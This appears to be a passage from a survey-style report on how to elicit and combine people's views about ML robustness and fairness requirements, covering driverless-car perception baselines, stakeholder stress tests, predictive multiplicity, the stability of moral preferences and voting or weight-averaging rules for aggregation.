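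Average accuracy also hides which images a model gets wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing set of human answers about distorted images. They measured the severity of a distortion by its effect on people:

score = (ℓ_distorted − ℓ_undistorted) / s_undistorted

Here ℓ is the average of ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is a participant's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of that quantity on undistorted images. This scale comes directly from people's performance, so it doesn't depend on an image-quality formula such as VIF. Xu and colleagues excluded images so distorted that people were only guessing, because human answers for those images provide no standard for a model to meet.

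People often outperformed the models under strong blur. People's mistakes were also more like one another's than like any model's, even when the model was just as accurate. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch. Their models scored between 0 and 0.4 against people, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap in errors than chance and 1 means erring on exactly the same images.

The requirements of Hu and colleagues compare averages. A driverless car could therefore meet them by overlooking as few pedestrians as a human driver does, even if it overlooks some in broad daylight, when pedestrians reasonably expect drivers to see them. To rule this out, a developer could add a requirement for images that nearly everyone recognizes.

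The comparisons are somewhat dated. Li and colleagues included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and Xu and colleagues tested older types of model, so current models probably do better. Where models already surpass people, matching human performance is too weak a requirement.

### Letting stakeholders supply the test cases

A more direct way to learn what people think a system should withstand is to ask them for examples. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) propose that each stakeholder assemble one or more "stress tests", which are collections of examples with a pass mark, usually a minimum accuracy. A system is "fair with respect to" a set of tests if it passes all of them. They want every claim of fairness to come with an answer to the question "Fair under what examples, and collected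 by whom?"

The proposal treats unfairness as a failure to cope with different data, which is also a failure of robustness. In Wing's notation D, M ⊨ P, the stakeholders supply the data D. Lopez-Paz and colleagues show how familiar complaints could become tests. Some cameras wrongly detected blinks when photographing Asian people, so a test could contain photographs of Asian people with open eyes. Captioning software did worse with women's voices, so another test could contain recordings of women.

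An association of wheelchair users could do the same for a driverless car. It might supply 500 photographs of wheelchair users crossing roads at night and require the car to detect the wheelchair user in 99% of them. The association would be giving its opinion about what the car should withstand, whether or not a crowdworker could spot the wheelchair in 200 milliseconds.

A test can consist of a single example. Lopez-Paz and colleagues mention software that gave non-human labels to photographs of Black people. One such error barely affects average accuracy, but they consider it enough to make the whole system unacceptable. If we split a test of 100 examples into 100 separate tests, the system must get every example right. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each example would do so only 37% of the time.

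If a system must pass every stakeholder's test before anyone may use it, each stakeholder has a veto. Two stakeholders may label the same image differently, in which case no model can pass both their tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect the tests to reflect competing interests and deliberately do not combine the results into an overall score. A failed test should instead start a discussion about whether to improve the data, narrow the system's use or abandon the system.

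They also exclude mislabelled, synthetic and adversarial examples, because a dishonest participant could use them to produce any result. This protects the tests but rules out Hu and colleagues' altered images and simulations of rare accidents that nobody has photographed. Someone must also decide which examples are genuine, and that person gains some control over the result.

Developers could cheat by training on the test examples, so stakeholders may keep the examples secret and report only the score. Stakeholders, in turn, may lack access to the model. Loan applicants, for example, can collect examples of loan decisions but cannot run them through a bank's model without the bank's cooperation. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that regulation could help stakeholders get access. It could also help with the expense of collecting examples, since a car manufacturer can afford to collect far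 more than an association of pedestrians.

### What people want when equally good models disagree

A decision can be fragile even when nobody changes the input. Suppose a lender trains two models, h₁ and h₂, that are about equally accurate. If h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some applicant x, that applicant's result depends on which model the lender happened to choose. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) regard a lack of robustness as a form of predictive multiplicity, because a fragile prediction implies that another reasonable model would have given a different answer.

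Multiplicity can affect many people. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates for the COMPAS records that equally good linear models disagreed on 44% of defendants, and equally good decision trees disagreed on 69%.

The survey measured people's opinions rather than their visual perception. The researchers first asked 199 people to judge the stakes and uncertainty of 18 decisions, then chose eight of the decisions, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades. In the main survey, 358 US crowdworkers read an explanation of multiplicity and answered a question that checked their understanding. Each participant then rated the fairness of a system for one of the eight decisions, before and after learning that a second model was just as good but gave some people different results.

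Participants then made eight choices between pairs of ways to handle the disagreements. There were up to six options:

- let a human expert decide
- train a more complex model and use its answer
- keep using the original model
- choose at random
- always give the favourable result
- always give the unfavourable result

Participants chose the human expert in 79.5% of the pairings that included one, more often than any other option. They chose the random decision in only 27.9% of its pairings. They chose the more complex model more often than chance would predict, but generally disliked keeping the original model, which is the usual practice. Their preference for a human was stronger when the stakes were high.

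This preference doesn't seem to come from how Meyer and colleagues asked the question. Before showing participants the options, they asked an open question about how the organization should decide when the models disagree. A majority mentioned a human decision-maker, including over 80% of those who considered tumour detection, access to preventive care or job probation.

Learning about multiplicity did not significantly change overall ratings of fairness. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the system's outcomes fell by about 0.12 points, while ratings of whether using it was appropriate rose by about 0.13. Only the first change fits the researchers' expectation that multiplicity would seem unfair. Participants may not have fully understood this difficult idea, or may have thought other unknowns about the system mattered more. None of them learned that the models disagreed about their own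 case, though learning this might have changed their minds.

The results suggest a requirement for handling fragile decisions. If a rounding error in an applicant's income would reverse a loan decision, for example, the lender could pass the case to a loan officer. Robustness researchers often suggest that a model should abstain in such cases, but Meyer and colleagues note that, in practice, abstaining can mean refusing the loan. Fragile cases would then always get the unfavourable result, which was one of the options participants liked least.

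Human review is expensive, though. If 44% of 10,000 loan applications were subject to multiplicity, loan officers would have to review 4,400 of them. The survey attached only a small cost to some options, such as $5 on an airline ticket. People usually preferred to avoid the cost, except in decisions about tumours, preventive care and job probation, where it made no significant difference. Meyer and colleagues suggest using a more complex model to reduce the number of disagreements and sending only the remaining cases to a person. Human experts also disagree, so an applicant's result could still depend on who reviews the case.

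### From eyesight to requirements

Hu and colleagues present their rule as a minimum, and it is a sensible one for tasks that people do well. If almost anyone can see a car through light frost, a driverless car that misses it is hard to defend. But people can't see well at night or in fog, and a manufacturer that did no more than the rule requires would keep these limitations even if better sensors could remove them. An attacker might also put a conspicuous sticker on a traffic sign, and Borji argues that systems should withstand such changes whether or not people notice them.

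The choice of participants matters more for specialized tasks. A medical system should not be excused for missing a tumour in a noisy scan because a crowdworker would miss it too. Borji thinks the correct answer should come from experts or physical measurements rather than the average person. A radiologist's performance would be a more suitable minimum, but a patient could still reasonably want the system to find tumours that radiologists miss.

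Measuring human eyesight also doesn't show which errors are worse. In Hu and colleagues' test, missing a car and reporting one that isn't there reduce accuracy equally. But a false alarm may make the car brake suddenly, endangering its passenger, while a missed detection may kill a pedestrian. Metric elicitation can measure how people weigh such errors, as Ali and colleagues did for missed cancers and false alarms, but the weights would have to come from the people at risk.

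A requirement based on the range of changes that humans tolerate can also be stricter than necessary. Hu and colleagues varied the settings of each transformation uniformly, but acknowledge that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics. A developer who spends money on making those cars robust to snow has less to spend on making them robust to heavy rain.

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, base limits on perceptual uncertainty on the harm that errors could cause. Engineers list the situations a car may encounter, work out how a wrong perception in each could cause a crash, and set limits on uncertainty that keep the risk reasonable. For detecting pedestrians, the specification could cover their posture, movement and clothing, the lighting, and whether something partly hides them. Both researchers later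 worked with Hu on the human-tolerated range. The two approaches complement each other, since the range shows what an attentive person could manage and the crash analysis shows where that isn't enough.

The analysis still depends on what counts as a reasonable risk. Engineers can estimate that detecting people in dark clothing from 60 metres instead of 40 would prevent a certain number of crashes, but pedestrians, passengers and taxpayers may disagree about whether the improvement is worth its price. In 2022, Tocchetti and colleagues identified the absence of human-centred work as a gap in robustness research. One way to start filling it is to adapt the workshops in which blind people described what makes an image of a guide cane wrong. A developer could ask pedestrians, including those who use canes or wheelchairs, in which situations they most need a car to notice them, and then collect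 test images of those situations.

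## Checking whether the answers are informed and stable

Two studies of what ordinary people think is fair got conflicting results. Demographic parity fitted most participants' choices in the 2019 experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, but nobody chose it in the 2026 credit study by Luo and colleagues. A developer who read only one of these studies could become sure of a conclusion that the other contradicts.

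### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | 2019 experiments | 2026 credit study |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Risk of reoffending or skin cancer | Credit rating |
| What participants saw about each person | Gender, race, the true outcome and two predictions | 20 features, the true outcome and one prediction |
| Definitions | Four, which participants did not see listed | Eight, plus the option to write one |
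| Explanation | None | Plain descriptions with strengths and limitations |
| Participants | US crowdworkers, 74% of them liberal | People recruited locally in Glasgow, mostly with degrees |
| Answer | One definition per person, inferred from choices | One definition per feature, stated by the person |

Part of the disagreement may be only apparent. Participants in the credit study chose conditional statistical parity 18 times. This definition compares people who share a relevant characteristic, such as time in their job. The 2019 pictures showed no such characteristic, and without one the definition amounts to demographic parity. The simple version of counterfactual fairness has a similar problem. If an algorithm flags only the black women, and participants can see nothing else about them, they will naturally guess that it is using race and gender. So people who favored either definition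 could have looked like supporters of demographic parity in 2019. Those two definitions account for 49 of the credit study's 128 feature-definition pairings, or 38%. One participant in 2019 wrote that they would have liked to know people's age and education.

Differences between the samples seem less important, at least on the traits that Srivastava and colleagues recorded. In the crime scenario, demographic parity fitted the answers of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, and of 77% of people without a degree and 79% of people with one. But all these participants were crowdworkers, who may differ from people willing to spend two hours at a university. Careless answering doesn't explain why demographic parity fitted so many participants either, because randomly generated answers were not especially likely to match it.

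Other studies found less support for demographic parity than the 2019 experiments did. *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) cites two of them. In a study of bail by Harrison and colleagues, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates. In a study of hiring by Sengewald and colleagues, participants found equal opportunity and equalized odds fairer than demographic parity.

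### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could vary the differences independently within one study. Suppose 800 people take part, and the researcher randomly assigns each of them to one side of five splits:

- The decision is about reoffending or about loans.
- The records show only group and outcome, or also each person's relevant history.
- The list of definitions has four entries or eight.
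- The descriptions leave out the definitions' limitations or include them.
- Participants compare algorithms and then choose from the list, or the other way round.

Everyone does both tasks, so the researcher gets an inferred definition and a stated one from each person. The five splits divide people into 32 groups of 25. These groups are too small to study individually, but each split compares 400 people with 400 others. That comparison would detect a difference of 10 percentage points in support for demographic parity about four times out of five. If one split changes the effect of another, the change would have to be about 20 points to be detected as often. The researcher can't randomly make someone a crowdworker or a loan applicant, so they should recruit both and interpret the comparison between them more cautiously.

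If 60% of people choose demographic parity when they see only groups and outcomes, but 15% do when they also see job histories, the 2019 result probably reflects the information missing from the pictures. If people's comparisons point to demographic parity in every version, but they then choose a different definition from the list, the result comes from the method. The researcher should show those people both results and ask which one they stand by.

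Agreement between the two methods would still not be enough. People can misunderstand a definition consistently, or prefer it consistently because it favours them.

### Do people understand the definitions?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) presented definitions as rules that a hiring manager must follow and asked nine questions about what each rule allows. One question was whether demographic parity always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because if 20 men and 20 women apply for ten jobs and the ten best applicants are seven women and three men, the manager must still make offers to five of each.

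In the first survey, 147 people correctly answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions about demographic parity. In the second, 349 people each saw one of four rules (demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates) and averaged 53% on the questions the researchers kept for scoring. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed every answer would get over 40% right on average.

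Scores were lowest for equal false negative rates, 11 percentage points below demographic parity after the researchers adjusted for education. Several participants couldn't see why a manager would reject any qualified candidates. This rule is equal opportunity stated negatively, because if 90% of the qualified candidates in each group get offers, 10% in each group don't. Participants might well have found the positive wording easier. The low score is less reliable than the others, since the answers about this rule were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only four of the nine questions.

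Asking people to explain a rule in their own words is a better check of understanding than asking them whether they understand it. In the second survey, people who explained the rule correctly scored 83% and those who got it wrong scored 52%, while people's confidence had no relation to their scores. Some people also ignore the rule they are supposed to apply. In the first survey, 57 of 146 said they had relied partly or wholly on their own ideas of what was right, and they scored about two points lower than the rest. If such a person rates equal opportunity as fair, they may be rating some other rule.

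People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the second survey the correlation was only −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. The pattern was clearer in the first survey, where people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed averaged 5.5. Perhaps some supporters hadn't noticed what the rule forbids, or perhaps people who dislike a rule read it more carefully. Either way, approval from people who fail the test is weak evidence.

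A developer could use the lending example to test understanding by asking whether a bank that approves 54 of 60 repayers in group A and 27 of 30 in group B satisfies equal opportunity. Scores near the level of guessing are a warning, and so is a difference in preferred definition between people who pass and people who fail. Excluding everyone who fails would distort the sample. In Saha and colleagues' second survey, people with a degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school, so exclusion would mostly remove less educated people. It is better to explain the rule again in different words, retest, and report the results both with and without those who still fail.

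### Does an explanation inform people or steer them?

Kandul and colleagues tested whether structured guidance changes which definition of fairness people choose. In Zurich, 109 science and engineering students (average age 23) judged how an employment agency used a model to allocate places in a job coaching programme. The model favoured white job seekers over black ones. About half of the students chose one of four definitions without guidance.

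The others first answered two questions, which together determined their definition. The first was who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and then find a job, or everyone the model is right about. The second was whether all job seekers deserve the same average benefit, or only those who would find a job after coaching. All the students then calculated the gap between the groups under their own definition and rated the fairness of the allocation from 1 to 7. The counts below follow from the totals in the paper.

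| What must be equal across groups | Gap | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 points | 19 of 54 | 6 of 55 | 4.2 |
| Share selected among those who would find a job (equal opportunity) | 9 points | 17 of 54 | 31 of 55 | 3.4 |
| Share selected (demographic parity) | 21 points | 14 of 54 | 8 of 55 | 3.0 |
| Share of the whole group selected and then finding a job | 23 points | 4 of 54 | 10 of 55 | 2.5 |

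Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people make more informed choices, but random answering could also explain the results. Three of the six routes through the guided questions lead to equal opportunity, so people who answered at random would reach it half the time, whereas people who picked at random from a list of four definitions would choose it a quarter of the time. The guided students' choices did not differ significantly from the pattern expected from random answers. Kandul and colleagues emphasize the increase for the last definition, from 4 of 54 to 10 of 55, and report a test statistic of 3.28. However, those counts give a statistic of only about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

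Guidance made no significant difference to the fairness ratings, but these varied with the gap that students had just calculated. Students who had calculated a gap of 5 points rated the same allocation much fairer than students who had calculated a gap of 23. The students had chosen their own definitions, so those who cared more about inequality may also have picked the definitions with larger gaps. Even so, an organization that wanted a favourable rating would have reason to guide people towards equal accuracy. Kandul and colleagues warn that others could use such guidance to manipulate people.

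Because the study compared guided students with unguided ones, it can't show that any individual changed their mind about a definition. Luo and colleagues did see individuals change their minds, though about which features they most wanted to protect. After working with the definitions, 10 of their 26 participants revised these choices, most by changing a single feature. One replaced credit history with age, reasoning that age "really does not matter" for a loan, whereas credit history does.

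To check whether an explanation steers respondents, a developer can ask them to choose a definition before and after reading it, and work out in advance what results random answers would produce. The developer can also have two people who favour different definitions each write an explanation, and give each version to half of the respondents. If respondents end up preferring the definition favoured by the writer of their explanation, their answers are weak evidence of their own views. The developer should then give everyone both explanations, in random order, and see whether a preference remains.

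### Would people answer differently if it counted?

In the two conflicting studies, nobody's loan or prison sentence depended on the answers. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to measure how much this matters. The plan was to pay 1,000 US crowdworkers to transcribe lines of handwriting and then let them vote on how to divide a bonus, which could depend on how much each person had done and how well. The possible rules closely resemble fairness definitions. A rule under which pay doesn't depend on a worker's group is like demographic parity, and one under which pay doesn't depend on group among people who did the same work is like equal opportunity.

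Half of the workers would cast a hypothetical vote, while for the other half the researchers would pick one vote at random and carry it out, so that nobody could gain by voting for a rule they didn't want. Half of each group would also see the lowest, highest and average payment under each rule. The paper proposes this experiment but reports no results, so it doesn't estimate the gap between hypothetical and real preferences. With 250 people in each of the four conditions, a gap of about 9 percentage points between any two would be larger than chance usually produces.

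If people vote differently once the money is real, their hypothetical votes may still be right. If fast transcribers switch to paying by the line and slow ones switch to equal shares, real stakes have mostly added self-interest. Konow, who wants to ask impartial spectators, would then trust the hypothetical votes more. If fast and slow transcribers all move in the same direction, they probably hadn't thought the hypothetical question through.

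A bank can't let survey respondents set its lending policy, but their answers could decide something small, such as how to share out a limited number of fee waivers. Peng and colleagues also propose learning how hypothetical votes translate into real ones under one set of conditions, then using that to predict real votes under another. If that worked, a developer could use a small survey with real consequences to correct a large, cheap one.

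### Do people prefer whatever favours them?

The clearest evidence of self-interest comes from an experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), in which crowdworkers rated an algorithm less fair when it denied them a qualification for better-paid tasks. The researchers told participants that the algorithm had examined their work history, but actually assigned "pass" or "fail" at random and revealed this only at the end. Participants also saw the algorithm's error rates, which were either similar across groups or very different, for example 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women.

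Across 579 responses, being failed by the algorithm lowered people's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. By these estimates, people rate a biased algorithm that passed them about 0.6 points fairer than an unbiased one that failed them. A bank that surveyed only its approved customers would therefore get higher fairness ratings than if it surveyed all applicants.

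Self-interest may not explain the whole effect. The rating combined six questions, one of which was whether the process would make mistakes, and a skilled worker who fails has some reason to think it makes them. But people who expected to fail also gave higher ratings when they passed. If they had been judging only accuracy, an undeserved pass should have lowered their ratings.

People also judge a model's fairness partly by how it treats their own group. Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, ran three experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 participants, in which people could apply repeatedly for simulated loans. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to a "red" or "blue" group, and the biased model's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher for red applicants than for blue ones with the same credit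 score. Across the experiments, people rated a model less fair if it was biased against their own group, but they were no less likely to keep applying or to pay to improve their credit score.

Participants paid 50 coins to apply for a loan and received 100 if approved, so applying was worthwhile whenever the chance of approval exceeded 50%, however unfair the model was. A developer who treats continued use of a system as a sign that people find it fair would misread these participants.

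To look for self-interest, a developer can compare the answers of people whom a definition would help with the answers of people whom it would hurt. If 70% of group B and 30% of group A want demographic parity, an overall figure of 50% hides the disagreement between the groups. The developer can also ask people to choose as if they were equally likely to belong to either group. This answer should be reported alongside the original one and not replace it, because people who stand to lose from a definition may also know more about what the loss is like.

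### Would people give the same answer next week?

Neither the 2019 experiments nor the credit study repeated its questions on another day. The best evidence on stability comes from a different moral choice: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 choices in each session were the same every time, but the patients swapped sides and their features appeared in a different order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. When nearly everyone agreed on the patient, people repeated their own answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial choices, they gave their less common answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only five people never changed any answer. Haste doesn't seem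 to explain the changes, because the less common answers took longer. On one choice, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the more common ones.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. In each session, participants chose between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the choices were repeated, and each of these was shown twice per session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% of the time on the easiest choices and 20% on the hardest.

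A rate of 20% reflects more inconsistency than it seems to. Someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, because the usual answer is whichever one comes up more often. If someone gives their less common answer 20% of the time, any two of their answers to that question have a 32% chance of conflicting.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. A better benchmark than 100% is about 88%, the figure for a simulated person who followed fixed rules, because 60 answers can't determine a model exactly. Models of two different people made the same prediction for about 74% of pairs, only slightly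 less than for two sessions with the same person.

The rates for kidney choices may not hold for choices between fairness definitions. The pattern still matters for any method that learns from comparisons, because the most informative questions are the close calls, which people answer least consistently. Metric elicitation, for instance, deliberately moves towards close calls as it searches for a cut-off. If someone gives their less usual answer to a close call 20% of the time, they have only a 33% chance of giving their usual answer to five close calls in a row.

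Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough when the answers are likely to be clear or the decision can tolerate some instability. For decisions as serious as kidney allocation or prison sentencing, they want researchers to repeat the questions on different days. A developer could repeat only the hard questions, compare how often answers change with the rate expected from coin tosses, and let people say they have no preference.

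### When a changed answer is noise and when it is learning

A low stability score doesn't show that someone answered badly. Suppose that over six repetitions one person answers A, A, A, B, B, B and another answers A, B, A, A, B, A. The first may have changed their mind halfway through, while the second seems to waver. Yet the first scores 50% for stability, the lowest possible, and the second scores 67%. The order of the answers is therefore worth examining, although one person's sequence is weak evidence, since six coin tosses produce exactly one switch about 16% of the time. Several related answers switching in the same session would be stronger evidence of a change of mind.

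Keswani and colleagues had this problem with their own data. Many of the people who mostly repeated their answers relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell which from people's choices alone and that future studies should also collect their reasons.

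Asking people for their reasons does help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by most of the same team, two participants who were asked to explain their answers changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. Another came to treat the number of hours a patient could work as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. These people had noticed a consideration they had missed, but a survey that recorded only their choices would have counted the change as inconsistency.

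Participants can also learn during an experiment. One participant in the 2019 study by Srivastava and colleagues wrote afterwards that the task had raised the question "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" Someone who starts to wonder about this on the tenth test may reasonably answer the next ten differently. But the method assumes that each person holds one definition throughout, so it could classify such a person as matching no definition.

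A change in someone's answer looks more like learning if it follows new information, the person can give a reason for it, and it lasts. It looks more like noise if it varies with the order of the options or the time of day. A change that follows an explanation could still come from steering, so the developer should check whether the person still gives the new answer after a week and after hearing a good argument for the other side. The simplest test is to show people both of their answers and ask which one they now endorse.

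If a person's answers to a repeated question differ because of noise, the developer should average them, but if they differ because the person has learned, the later answer should count. A developer who can't tell which it is can work out the preferred definition both ways, and the distinction matters only if the results differ. Keswani and colleagues found that instability is also a practical problem, because one type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

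Some people will keep changing their answer because they find the two options about equally good. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be following a stable strategy. Forcing a choice and averaging the results would make their indifference look like a slight preference, so the developer should record a tie. How the tie is broken would still matter to the kidney patients, even if the respondent doesn't mind.

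## Combining answers that disagree

Even when each person's answers are informed and stable, people disagree, as the participants in the child welfare interviews did about almost every pair of cases. A developer who needs a single requirement has to combine the answers, and the choice of method can determine the result.

### The same votes, three winners

Suppose 100 loan applicants rank three definitions of fairness:

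| Applicants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
| 35 | Predictive parity | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
| 25 | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes four common voting rules. On these answers they select three different winners.

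- Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. That is demographic parity, with 40.
- The single transferable vote eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those voters' next choice. Equal opportunity drops out, its 25 votes go to predictive parity, and predictive parity wins by 60 to 40.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Equal opportunity wins with 125 points, against 95 for predictive parity and 80 for demographic parity.
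- A Condorcet method looks for an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Equal opportunity does, by 60 to 40 and 65 to 35.

A developer who picked the rule after seeing the answers could therefore justify any of the three definitions, so the developer should announce the rule beforehand. Equal opportunity is the strongest choice here, since most applicants prefer it to each of the alternatives. But sometimes no definition wins in this way. Suppose a third of applicants rank the definitions in the order demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive parity. Another third rank them equal opportunity, predictive parity, demographic parity, and the rest rank them predictive parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity. Then two thirds prefer demographic parity to equal opportunity, two thirds prefer equal opportunity to predictive parity, and two thirds prefer predictive parity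 to demographic parity, so a majority would prefer another definition to whichever one the developer adopts.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is not peculiar to one voting rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result, when there are more than two options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all five of these conditions:

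- It works for every combination of rankings that people might give.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of a third.

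Head-to-head majority voting fails the condition about cycles. The Borda count fails the last condition, which also makes it easy to manipulate. Suppose three people rank four definitions, and each ranking gives three points to first place, two to second, one to third and none to last. One person puts equal opportunity first and demographic parity second, and the other two do the reverse, so demographic parity wins by 8 points to 7. If the first person dishonestly moves demographic parity to last place, it drops to 6 points and equal opportunity wins with 7.

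The theorem means that no rule can guarantee a clear majority ranking for all possible answers. Some sets of answers still produce one, as the 100 applicants' answers in the table do, with equal opportunity first and demographic parity last.

It also assumes that people provide only rankings. If they instead grade each definition as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", the developer can order the definitions by their median grade, and this method meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. Grading helps only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades may contain no more information than rankings, in which case a similar impossibility result applies.

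Another exception applies to tolerances, because they lie on a single scale. If each person has a favourite tolerance and likes others less the further they are from it, majority voting leads to the median. The median is also hard to manipulate. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people for the largest gap between groups that they would accept. The mean answer was 9.3% and the median was 9%. If the person who answered 30% had said 100%, the mean would have risen to 13.2%, but the median would not have changed. However, the median can be far from what a large minority would accept. If 51 people accept a gap of 20% and 49 accept only 2%, the median is 20%.

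### Averaging people's weights

Some methods estimate how much weight a person gives to each consideration, and a developer can average those weights across people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, applied this idea to data from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car should harm in an unavoidable accident. The data contained 18 million choices by 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. The method describes each option by a list of numbers, x, and each person by a list of weights, θ. A person prefers the option with the higher score θ · x, the sum of each number times its weight. The method then averages everyone's weights to score the options for the whole population.

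Researchers still combine answers this way. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants about 40 questions each to learn how they weighed goals such as equity and fewer deaths on the waiting list. They then averaged the weights and designed a policy for allocating hearts. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But the score uses the averaged weights, so it doesn't show how well the policy serves a participant whose weights were far from the average.

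In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined how averaging affects minorities. For simplicity, they assumed two groups, with everyone in a group having the same weights. They calculated how often the average agrees with the minority on choices where the two groups disagree.

Suppose 70% of a lender's applicants care only about narrowing the gap in approval rates, and 30% care only about narrowing the gap in true positive rates. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.7, 0.3). The groups disagree about two models when one model's approval gap is a points smaller and the other's true positive gap is b points smaller. The averaged weights favour the minority's model only if 0.3b > 0.7a, so b must be more than about 2.33 times a. If a is 2 points, then 4 points is too small for b (1.2 against 1.4), but 5 points is enough (1.5 against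 1.4).

Plotting each dispute as a point, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, turns this into a share of cases. A line from the origin to each point makes an angle between 0° and 90° with the horizontal axis, and the minority wins when that angle is greater than 66.8°. If the angles are spread evenly, the minority wins over 23.2° of the 90°, or in 26% of disputes. A minority of 10% needs b to be more than nine times a, and wins only 7%.

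In general, the minority's share is the angle between the majority's weights and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' weights. This gives the following results:

| Angle between the groups' weights | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |
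| 170° | 94% | 4% | 1% |

So averaging is nearly proportional when the groups almost agree, and gives the minority very little when they want nearly opposite things.

Counting cases understates how well averaging serves the minority at 90°. The minority wins the disputes in which the most is at stake on its criterion relative to the majority's. In the lending example, these disputes contain 39% of the total difference in true positive gaps, which is more than the minority's 30% share of the population. The percentages are for a lender that uses the rule many times, such as whenever it updates its model. If a lender chooses a model only once, the minority gets either its preferred model or nothing.

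*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) reports that at angles up to 90°, all five rules it tested, including averaging, gave both groups more than their proportional share. This seems to contradict Feffer and colleagues, but the measure also counts choices on which the groups already agree. In the lending example, the groups agree on half of all pairs of models, so the minority gets its preferred model 63% of the time overall. The two papers agree about groups that strongly oppose each other. As the angle approaches 180°, averaging and the Borda count both leave the minority with almost nothing.

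### When people misreport their weights

These percentages assume honest answers. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence by misreporting its weights. In the lending example it would report about (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted a wider gap in true positive rates. If the minority honestly reports (0, 1), the average is

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0),

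which considers only the approval gap. The majority then wins every dispute, and the minority can't improve its position by changing its own report. The same holds whenever the groups reach a stable point at which neither would gain by reporting something else. If the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things, no stable point exists.

A developer could prevent this lie by accepting only positive weights, which would restore the minority's 26%. People who care about both criteria could still exaggerate, for example by reporting (1, 0) when their true weights are (0.8, 0.6). Lying is probably harder when the developer infers the weights from comparisons, because people have to answer every question as someone with the false weights would.

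Taking the median of each weight separately stops individuals from gaining by lying, but groups can still gain by lying together. It also protects minorities less. In the lending example the median weights are (1, 0), so the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest.

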